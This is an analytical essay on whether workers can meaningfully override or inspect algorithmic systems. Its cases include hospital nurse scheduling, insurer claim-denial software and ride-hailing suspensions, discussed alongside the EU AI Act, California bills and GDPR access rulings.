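In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, reported by the Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses in facilities where software predicts patient outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement. This is not always a problem, because a nurse can still treat the patient differently, and leaving the score unedited makes it easier to check later how well the software performed. But she needs a way to change the score when it directly determines something else, for instance how many nurses work the next shift.

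HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital chain, uses a scheduling tool called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. The tool, which HCA developed with the data company Palantir, combines forecasts of patient demand with nurses' preferences to plan staffing 30 days ahead. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, opens with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She works a shift she had asked not to work, because in a week she could not find anyone on staff who could override the scheduling system.

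A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the schedules Timpani published. He said that a team in Nashville controlled them and that staff could reach that team only through the app (El Financiero, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos*, 2026). Nurses in the study also described six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and a badly understaffed intensive care shift.

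HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. It also said nurses get 98% of their shift preferences and can use the app to request changes and swap shifts. It argued that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the tool's impact.

The sample is small. Wells and Park held focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, then a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, which is campaigning against Timpani, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are. But HCA's 98% doesn't resolve Luke's complaint either. At that rate, 20,000 of every million preferences go unmet, and it matters to those nurses whether someone nearby can fix the schedule.

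Both accounts could be true. HCA described what nurse leaders are allowed to do when patients need it, while Luke described what happens when a staff nurse wants a schedule changed. His managers may have permission to make changes but not use it, or the permission may cover gaps in patient care but not a nurse's sixth shift in a row. A log of the changes local managers made at each hospital would help settle the question.

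HCA staff said in 2023 that a manager reviews each generated schedule, and that the new process had cut scheduling time from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. If a unit has 50 nurses who each work 13 shifts a month, an hour allows less than six seconds per assigned shift. Most assignments need no attention, so an hour may be enough for a good schedule, but it would not be enough to repair a bad one.

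The dispute continued in December 2026, when HCA nurses protested in Tampa, Florida. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) cites a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. The survey found that Timpani made understaffed shifts more likely. One emergency nurse said it created partial shifts when her department didn't need extra staff and left gaps at busy times. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals get patients into beds faster and prevents deaths.

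### Seventy-two seconds a case

A reviewer with 400 flagged cases in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds per case if she never takes a break. If a proper review takes six minutes, she can do 80, and the employer would need five reviewers for all 400.

If there is only one reviewer for the 400 cases, she has to ration her time. She could glance at each case for 10 seconds and fully review those that look doubtful. That would allow 70 full reviews, while the other 330 cases would get only the glance. This works if errors are visible in 10 seconds, but a denial that is wrong because of something on page 40 of the patient's file looks just like a correct one at a glance.

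Requiring extra steps to override the software makes the shortage of time worse. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes for 400 cases and needs only a minute to judge each one, but every override also requires a four-minute form. Judging all the cases leaves her 80 minutes, enough for 20 forms. If the software is wrong in 40 cases and she recognises every error, she has time to correct only half.

In August 2026 the market research firm Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

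Many overrides make decisions worse, but a form that workers must complete before overriding is a poor filter. It mostly stops overrides by people who are busy, and the busiest nurse may have the sickest patients. It is better to let the override take effect immediately and ask for the explanation later, during paid working time.

The best-known example of short reviews comes from PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in March 2023. PxDx checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Internal documents indicated that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

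At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Reviewing them for six minutes each would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one doctor. The doctors had the formal authority to approve any of these claims, but they couldn't use it on files they hadn't opened.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple way of sorting codes, not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. It is true that nobody is denied care, but Cigna left out that a patient may have to pay the bill. If PxDx does only sort codes, and a mismatch of codes is all there is to decide, the doctor's signature adds nothing. Cigna could then call the denial automatic and have its doctors review the cases of patients who object.

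Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. One issue was that the plaintiffs' insurance plans left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge did not accept that software could take that role.

### Targets that count agreement

A worker with enough time and a working override control may still be unable to use it if her manager measures her by how closely she follows the output. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that this had happened at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the nH Predict algorithm, which compares an elderly patient with millions of earlier ones and estimates how many days she will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Case managers followed the patient's progress, and company physicians signed the denials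 when coverage ended.

According to STAT, managers told these employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated, and later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. If the 1% target applied to a whole caseload, a case manager with 20 patients, each estimated to stay 15 days, could deviate by only three days from the total of 300. If she kept one patient with a slow-healing hip in care four days longer than estimated, she would miss her target unless she sent another patient home early.

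A target like this also prevents the company from finding out how good the algorithm is. If staff make actual stays match the estimates, the estimates will look accurate even when patients needed longer or shorter stays.

UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and said it bases coverage on the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. That may well be formally right, but if the reported targets existed, staff had good reason to treat the guide as a limit.

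Relatives of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that the nH Predict algorithm has an error rate of 90%, because insurers or judges reversed about that share of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but nH Predict may not have caused the rise.

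In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The Cigna lawsuit was also allowed to continue because of how the insurer had described who decides. Neither ruling established whether software made the decisions.

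### Fear of discipline

Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the computer flagged a newly arrived elderly woman for sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts that the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed that she was a dialysis patient, for whom a large dose of fluid can be dangerous because failing kidneys can't remove it. When he raised this, his supervisor told him to follow the protocol. OR Manager (2025), summarising an Associated Press account, reports that the plan changed only after a physician stepped in.

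Hart had private information that decided the case, and he spoke up, but he lacked the authority to act on it. On a busier shift, he might not have found a physician nearby. The protocol had some justification, since sepsis kills quickly and delaying treatment to debate an alert can also be fatal. A hospital could keep treatment fast and still catch such cases by listing in advance the conditions, such as kidney failure, under which a nurse may hold the fluids until a physician has examined the patient.

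A nurse may be afraid to override an alert even when she has the authority to. Suppose she is 70% sure an alert is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to the protocol. If she overrides it and is right, probably nobody will notice, but if she is wrong, she may have to explain to a disciplinary panel why she ignored a warning. Following the alert is safer for her even if she is 95% sure it is wrong, although overriding it may be better for the patient.

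In the Black Book survey, only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI. About half said that their employer used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said that managers treated the output as objective even when it lacked context. A third had become less willing to report a near miss. The percentages are rough because the survey had only 202 respondents. A nurse who feels unsafe may also be wrong about what her manager would do, but the belief is enough to stop her from overriding. An employer that doesn't punish reasonable overrides therefore has to make that known, for example by discussing good overrides at staff meetings.

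In WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), the president of the nurses' organising committee accused Timpani of "incorrectly disciplining nurses". In that case the nurse is a monitored worker, and the manager who could drop the charge needs usable authority to do so.

### Blame for a system one barely controls

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the role of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

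One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system had sent a valve the command to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. But the valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators' errors.

The term is easy to overuse, because an operator near a failing machine can also be at fault. The Uber safety driver who was watching a show when her test car killed a pedestrian pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, though the company had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself. She deserved some of the blame, but the term fits to the extent that she also took blame that belonged to the company.

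Khan applies Elish's idea to workers who receive algorithmic recommendations. If an insurer describes its algorithm as only a guide, a wrong denial is blamed on the worker who signed it, regardless of her targets or how many seconds she had for each claim. Her sign-off can therefore benefit the employer even when she catches no errors.

People in this position don't necessarily feel responsible, which may affect how they do the work. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online watched ten flights of a delivery drone. Something went wrong in each flight, such as a broken camera or bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose a response or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out responses it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last flight, every available response led to a crash.

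Participants with only one response to choose felt less morally responsible for the drone's crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to disappear. All participants could formally refuse by rejecting every response, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing couldn't save the drone.

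Participants with only one available response saved more drones than the others, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct response available until the last flight. Reducing six responses to two gave no significant improvement. So in this experiment, restricting responses helped only when it removed the choice that oversight is supposed to preserve. The participants weren't drone operators and had nothing at stake, and feeling responsible isn't the same as overseeing well. Still, an employer who lets a claims reviewer do nothing but approve the AI's denials should not expect her to feel responsible for them.

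Overriding an AI may not protect a worker in court, even when the worker follows standard practice instead. In an experiment published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had followed or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug. The patient was harmed in every scenario. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably for following the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the physician did not get a comparable benefit from rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose.

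In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues published a similar experiment about radiologists. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had failed in his duty of care.

| What the AI had done | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
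| It found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both rows, but he looked worse when he had disagreed with the AI. When participants also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case, but only slightly in the lung cancer case. Workers need a local record of the AI's errors to judge its recommendations, and an employer who keeps one may therefore also be able to protect them in court.

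Participants in both experiments read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but physicians also respond to what they fear a jury might do. These results suggest that agreeing with the AI is usually the legally cautious choice, even for a physician who has good reasons to disagree.

### What the law asks of employers

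The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

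A missing override control would violate Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If the Act covers too little time or targets that reward agreement, it does so in Article 26, which sets no minimum time per case and no limit on targets. A reviewer given 72 seconds for a six-minute review arguably lacks both authority and support, but a regulator or court will have to decide that. Neither article expressly protects an overseer from punishment for overriding, although the EU's separate directive on platform work does.

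An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 also gave employers more time to prepare. It moved the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and managing workers. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

Most American law on the subject is state law. Khan sorts the laws and bills into four types, which differ in how many of the obstacles they address.

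| Type | What it requires | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Some human involvement | A 2025 Kentucky law on the public sector, under which the need for review depends on the risk or use | The reviewer signs without reading |
| Worker in command | The worker may reject, change or override the output | A federal bill of 2025, the Right to Override Act, for health workers | She lacks time or faces a target |
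| More weight for the worker's evaluation | A person gathers evidence independently of the output | A 2026 Washington bill on school discipline | She looks only for evidence that supports the output |
| Protected functions | The employer may not give certain tasks to AI | A 2026 Illinois bill on nursing | Other tasks remain open to automation |

The second type creates formal permission to override, but it makes that authority usable only if the law also addresses working conditions. Few of the bills Khan describes do. One exception is an early version of SB 1011, a California bill on critical infrastructure, which would have banned companies from designing systems or setting performance metrics that could pressure workers into accepting an AI model's recommendations. Legislators later removed this ban but kept the workers' "unimpeded authority" to override. If STAT's account is right, the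 ban is the part that would have helped naviHealth's case managers, had it applied to insurers.

The third type helps workers in a different way, because a person who must gather her own evidence needs time to do it. California's SB 947, which covers decisions about employees, is of this type and is now law. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that from July 2027, a person must back up any discipline or dismissal based on software output with other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work.

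### The California veto

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that addressed workers' fear of retaliation and blame. According to a California State Assembly (2026) analysis, the April version required health facilities to tell staff who use a clinical decision support system that they may override it when their judgement, the standard of care or the law calls for it. It also prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the output or relying on it. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to a May summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

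Holland & Knight explain that the bill would also have barred anyone who develops, modifies, selects or deploys such a system from using a clinician's failure to override it as a "superseding cause" defence. That defence argues that a later event broke the link between the defendant's actions and the harm. Hospitals and software companies could not have used it to escape their own liability, but a patient could still have sued a careless nurse. Khan therefore goes too far in describing the bill as protecting health workers from liability.

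National Nurses United (2026) argued that nurses need to be able to reject outputs without fear of retaliation, and that companies should not be able to scapegoat a worker who used their tool. The survey in which most nurses did not feel safe overriding gives some support to the first claim. The second is a demand for legal protection from what Elish calls the crumple zone, where a worker is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

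Hospitals objected that overrides would go unsupervised. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* states that the bill would have barred hospitals from taking adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". In an August letter to the state senate, the California Hospital Association (2026) and its allies argued that clinicians already keep full oversight and that AI only assists them. A California State Assembly analysis lists the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, among the opponents, so the dispute wasn't simply between clinicians and their employers.

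The tracker overstates what the bill did. According to the licensing board, workers still had to meet the standard of care, and the ban covered only retaliation based solely on the override or reliance. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for neglecting a patient. But neglect is hard to separate from an override when the override is the alleged neglect. If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the hospital will say it is punishing poor care, and the nurse will say it is punishing the override. Somebody then has to judge whether dismissing the alert was medically reasonable.

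Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, objecting that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise and that the "solely based on" test was impractical. The physician Azra Bihorac, who compares the governor's decisions in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), points out that his veto message doesn't discuss the limit on blaming clinicians in court. So his reasons for rejecting that part are unknown.

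The objection about expertise is sound, but it concerns who should judge the overrides. A new bill could have the Commissioner consult a panel of nurses and physicians, or it could protect any override for which the worker recorded a clinical reason at the time. The second option would still let hospitals look for patterns of poor overrides, which they have good reason to do because people often override badly. It would also add to nurses' paperwork unless the record were very short. The limit on the superseding cause defence needs no ruling from the Commissioner and could pass separately.

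On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians in California must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI output informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The law covers systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and exempts administrative tools. A staff scheduler like Timpani would probably fall outside it, even though the number of nurses on a shift affects how much time each has to exercise her judgement.

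AB 1979 preserves the nurse's judgement but doesn't specify what happens to her if she overrides the software. As Bihorac notes, existing professional duties and liability rules still apply, so she can be held responsible for a bad decision whether she follows the software or overrides it. Some unions have negotiated rules on human review. For everyone else, much depends on what the Medical Board and the other professional boards that enforce the law accept as reasonable steps. They could accept a written policy permitting overrides as enough, or ask how many cases each nurse had to review in a shift and what happened to the last person who disagreed with the software.

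## What monitored workers can see of the data held about them

When software rates a worker's conduct, the output goes to a manager who decides what to do about it but usually wasn't there. She sees that a delivery was 16 minutes late or that a call lasted an hour, and often she can't check the record the way a nurse can retake a pulse. The worker knows that the road was closed or that the caller was suicidal. He is often the only person who could notice that an input is wrong or misleading, and he can do that only if he is able to see it.

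An employer can disclose four things to a monitored worker: that it uses a system, what kinds of data the system collects, the records it holds about the worker, and how those records led to the output. A courier who knows only that software rates his reliability can ask questions about it. If he also knows that the software uses location data, he may wonder whether his old phone is reporting his location incorrectly. With access to his own records, he can find any wrong entry, and he can learn from an account of how the records led to his rating whether that entry affected it.

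A company can put a notice and a list of data types in its privacy policy, because these can be the same for everyone. Records and reasons differ for every worker and cost more to provide, and companies have gone to court to withhold them.

### A courier suspended for late deliveries

A hypothetical platform scores its couriers' reliability over the past 30 days. Everyone starts with 100 points and loses 4 for each late delivery, and the platform suspends anyone with fewer than 80. One courier has 88 points after three late deliveries. On Tuesday evening he collects three meals and delivers them all on time, but his phone has no signal between 19:04 and 19:31. When the signal returns, the app sends all the delivery records at once, and the platform's server records 19:31 as the time of all three deliveries, so they count as late. The next morning he finds a message that reads "Reliability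 score 76. Minimum 80. Account suspended."

The record behind the message has six fields.

| Event | Time | Source | Inferred label | Rule applied | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected three meals | 18:58 | Restaurant's tablet | None | None | None |
| No location data | 19:04 to 19:31 | Courier's phone | Inactive | None | None |
| Delivered meal due at 19:15 | 19:31 | Platform's server | Late | Minus 4 points | 88 to 84 |
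| Delivered meal due at 19:22 | 19:31 | Platform's server | Late | Minus 4 points | 84 to 80 |
| Delivered meal due at 19:30 | 19:31 | Platform's server | Late | Minus 4 points | 80 to 76 |

A courier who sees this table can find the error in a minute. He could not have been at three addresses at 19:31, the entries come straight after a gap in the location data, and the times come from the server instead of his phone. He could see none of this from the score alone. Even if he knew the formula, he could only work out that the platform had counted six late deliveries, which would not surprise him in a month of several hundred.

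The label field separates what a device recorded from what the software inferred. For example, "inactive" is an inference from a phone having sent no data. Other inferences are more serious. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber suspended some European drivers between 2018 and 2022 after its software inferred that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares. But a driver may have taken the longer route because the police had closed a bridge.

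The courier can use the rule and its effect on his score to decide what is worth disputing. The word "inactive" did not lower his score, though he may resent it. Removing any one of Tuesday's late deliveries would bring him back to 80 points and reopen his account, so he needs proof for only one of them, perhaps a customer's message at 19:27 thanking him for the food.

If the score comes from a statistical model instead of fixed points, the platform can still fill in the last column by recalculating the score without each entry in turn. Removing one late delivery might change nothing while removing all three changes the score a lot, so the platform should also recalculate without any group of entries that share a cause, such as everything it received after the gap.

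### Comments before an entry counts

The platform could have avoided the suspension by asking the courier about the entries before using them. This could work as follows.

1. When the software adds an entry that would lower his score, the app tells the courier the same day, while he still remembers the delivery.
2. He can accept the entry, write a note or attach evidence, such as a photo of the meal at the customer's door.
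3. The entry has no effect until he has answered or a fixed period, say three days, has passed.
4. If he disputes it, a person reads his note before the entry counts.
5. The platform keeps the original entry and the note together, so that anyone who later uses one also sees the other.

The courier can add notes to the record but not change it, so he can't erase deliveries that really were late. He also has no reason to read about the hundreds that went well. If 10,000 couriers each get six damaging entries a month and dispute a tenth of them, staff have 6,000 notes to read. At three minutes each, that takes 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. Staff could save some of this time by grouping notes. If 40 couriers lost their signal in the same street on the same night, one correction should cover them all.

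Some entries, unlike those about late meals, are too urgent to wait three days. A platform that receives a report of an assault may have to suspend the courier before reading his comments.

### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Comments also help when a record is accurate but misleading, as the length of a telephone call can be. *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (The Markup, July 2026) reports accounts from seven current and former advice nurses at Kaiser, a health provider and California's largest private employer. They said that when nurses spend more than 15 minutes on a call, managers routinely criticise them or summon them to performance meetings, and that call time counts towards a monthly score. They also said Kaiser uses software to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive.

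One nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for over an hour until police arrived. She expected the call to distort her average for weeks. As a union steward, she has sat in meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length, though she has not seen anyone fired for it. Another nurse spoke to an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of hurting her own monthly score.

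A third nurse, Pa Vue, said she had lost points for repeating advice to a patient who might have had heart trouble. She has also seen nurses score lower after going against the software's recommendations. If that is right, Kaiser's monitoring discourages the overrides that nurses are supposed to make as workers advised by the software.

Kaiser denied the central claim, saying it does not use average handle time, the usual call-centre measure of call length, to assess performance or enforce limits on calls. It said people review and oversee any tools it uses, but it would not describe its systems, citing security and operational reasons.

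The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Managers could question individual long calls without using an average, or an efficiency score could depend on call length under another name. Seven nurses are a small group, and they spoke as their union was starting contract talks. Kaiser also has an interest in its denial, and only Kaiser has the records. It could settle much of the dispute by showing each nurse the parts of her monthly score and how it calculates them.

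A nurse who can't see the calculation can't tell how much one long call counts against her. Suppose managers want an average of no more than 15 minutes. She would need 50 calls averaging 14 minutes to offset one 65-minute call, or 200 calls averaging 14 minutes and 45 seconds. If Kaiser's denial is accurate, the long call doesn't count against her at all.

Nobody has shown that the pressure harmed patients. The nurses rarely learn what happened to a caller, and a 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times.

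### The right of access in Europe

Kaiser's nurses have no general right to see the data behind their scores. Workers in the European Union have that right under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article applies to anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, so a self-employed courier has the same right as an employee.

If a worker asks, the company must confirm whether it processes data about them and give them a copy of that data. If it makes automated decisions about them, it must also tell them so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

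The GDPR's duty to explain the logic is limited, however. It applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions. A company can therefore try to avoid explaining a decision by pointing to a person who took part in it, even if that person approves everything the software proposes. The worker would still get his records, but he might not learn how they led to his suspension.

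California's SB 947 will give employees a narrower right. If an employer disciplines or dismisses them primarily on the basis of software output, they may ask for a description of their own data that the system used, according to the National Law Review. A description may leave out the individual entries, where the courier would find his error.

### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on Article 15 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. It also sent her a score, but the score suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

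An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what CK would need at a minimum:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that all this was true. She would then have had much the same information as the courier has in his table, plus a way to test it.

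The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, but held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, not only the score it had sent her.

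For the courier, such an explanation might be "With five late deliveries instead of six, your account would have stayed open." This is short and clear, and he can infer that correcting one delivery is enough, but he needs his records to find out which one. The Court treats access to those records as part of the general right to see one's data and check that it is correct, so a worker should ask for both the explanation and the records.

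The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that a country may not decide the matter in advance like this.

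### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers had already tested these rights against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered Ola's automatic deductions for rides its software classed as invalid. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria for a deduction and how they affected the decision, so that drivers could check whether the decision was correct. But it rejected a request for all their personal data as too general, according to Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information*.

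Drivers therefore have to see enough of a company's data processing to know what to ask for, a practical problem that Lomas (2023) also raises in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*. Drivers who have never heard of fraud scores are unlikely to request theirs, so a list of the data types and scores a company uses is useful even though it contains no errors to correct.

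On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases, largely in the drivers' favour. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court found no evidence that this was much more than a symbolic act, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. As a result, Uber could not cite the staff's involvement as a reason to withhold an explanation. It also had to give the drivers the data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check its accuracy.

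In another of the cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber matches them with passengers, sets prices in advance and averages their ratings. The third case was about the "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile" that Ola used to allocate work. WageIndicator explains that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. Ola had sent some data as PDF files, which the court held do not count as machine-readable. TaxiPoint reports that drivers also won access to internal profiles and the performance tags attached to them.

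Some drivers who won in court still did not get the information. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April order in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber still hadn't provided meaningful information about the dismissals, and that the judge questioned whether the company was withholding it deliberately.

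In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily difficult for drivers to request their data, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Uber had also told drivers too little about how long it kept their data. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber a further €825 million over suspensions and account closures between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that no person took part in these decisions.

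Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, for example, it closed the accounts of 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That is a fair point about the size of the fine, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each driver who lost his income.

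### Objections to disclosure

Trade secrets justify withholding parts of a scoring method, but rarely a worker's own record. A credit agency has a better claim to secrecy than a delivery platform, because its formula is its product. A rival platform could learn how a delivery platform penalizes lateness by asking any of its couriers. In the Uber case, the court found that Uber had not shown that withholding everything was necessary and proportionate to protect its trade secrets.

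Giving disputed material to a court protects genuine secrets, but it is slow. CK won a final order for an explanation in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. A suspended courier can't wait that long, so a platform should give him his record at once and leave only the dispute about the formula to the court.

Records about a worker often contain data about other people. Uber's trip records show where passengers live, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court allowed Uber to blur the start and end points, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Blurring addresses would hardly hurt a courier who needs the delivery times, but it could stop a driver from showing that a detour was necessary. A company could let the driver view these details on screen for a disputed trip without giving him a copy.

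Customer ratings are harder to disclose safely. The court required Ola to provide them in anonymous form, but a driver who had only one passenger in a night would know who gave him one star, and that passenger may be afraid of him. Releasing ratings in batches of 20 or more would reduce this risk but make it harder for the driver to dispute a particular rating, so the company should be cautious about closing an account over a few bad ones.

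Companies also worry that workers will game rules they understand. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court rejected Uber and Ola's argument that explaining fraud allegations would undermine their security. (Despite the title, these rulings were about data.) The worry has some basis, since a dishonest driver who knew that software flagged any route more than 20% longer than the shortest could keep his detours to 19%. But a company can show a driver the flagged trip and the reason for the flag without publishing the threshold, and he can't alter a trip that is already over.

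Keeping the rules secret does not stop workers from adapting their behavior, because they adapt to the rules they imagine. If Kaiser's denial is true, the nurse held back from comforting a dying woman because of a rule that doesn't exist.

The last objection is that nobody can read so much data. A phone that reports its location every five seconds produces 5,760 entries in an eight-hour shift, and over 115,000 in a month of 20 shifts. A courier who received all of them might learn nothing, so the company should put the entries that changed his score at the top and supply the rest in a file that software can search. The ruling on Ola's PDFs matters because a driver can sort a spreadsheet by time and see three deliveries at 19:31, but would probably never find them in a PDF of several thousand pages.

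### Data that employers may not collect

Seeing the data held about them helps workers only if they have something to compare it with. Nurses told The Markup that in the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients. One nurse said it graded them wrongly "all the time". Nurses organised a petition, and the test ended that November, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. Kaiser declined to answer questions about it.

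When software rates something like a worker's tone of voice, limiting what is collected protects the worker better than a right to see the data. A courier can show that he delivered a meal at 19:26, but a nurse has no similar way to prove that she sounded kind at 10:15. A fuller record would only give her more detail about how the software rated her.

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data by measuring activity in an employee's nervous system. According to the National Law Review, the law exempts tools used to ensure safety, but the scope of this exemption is an open question. It might reasonably cover a camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep. But a hospital could also use it to justify monitoring nurses for stress, arguing that a stressed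 nurse endangers patients. A vendor might also claim that its software rates how a nurse sounds, not what she feels, and a court would then have to decide whether the ban covers Kaiser's tool.

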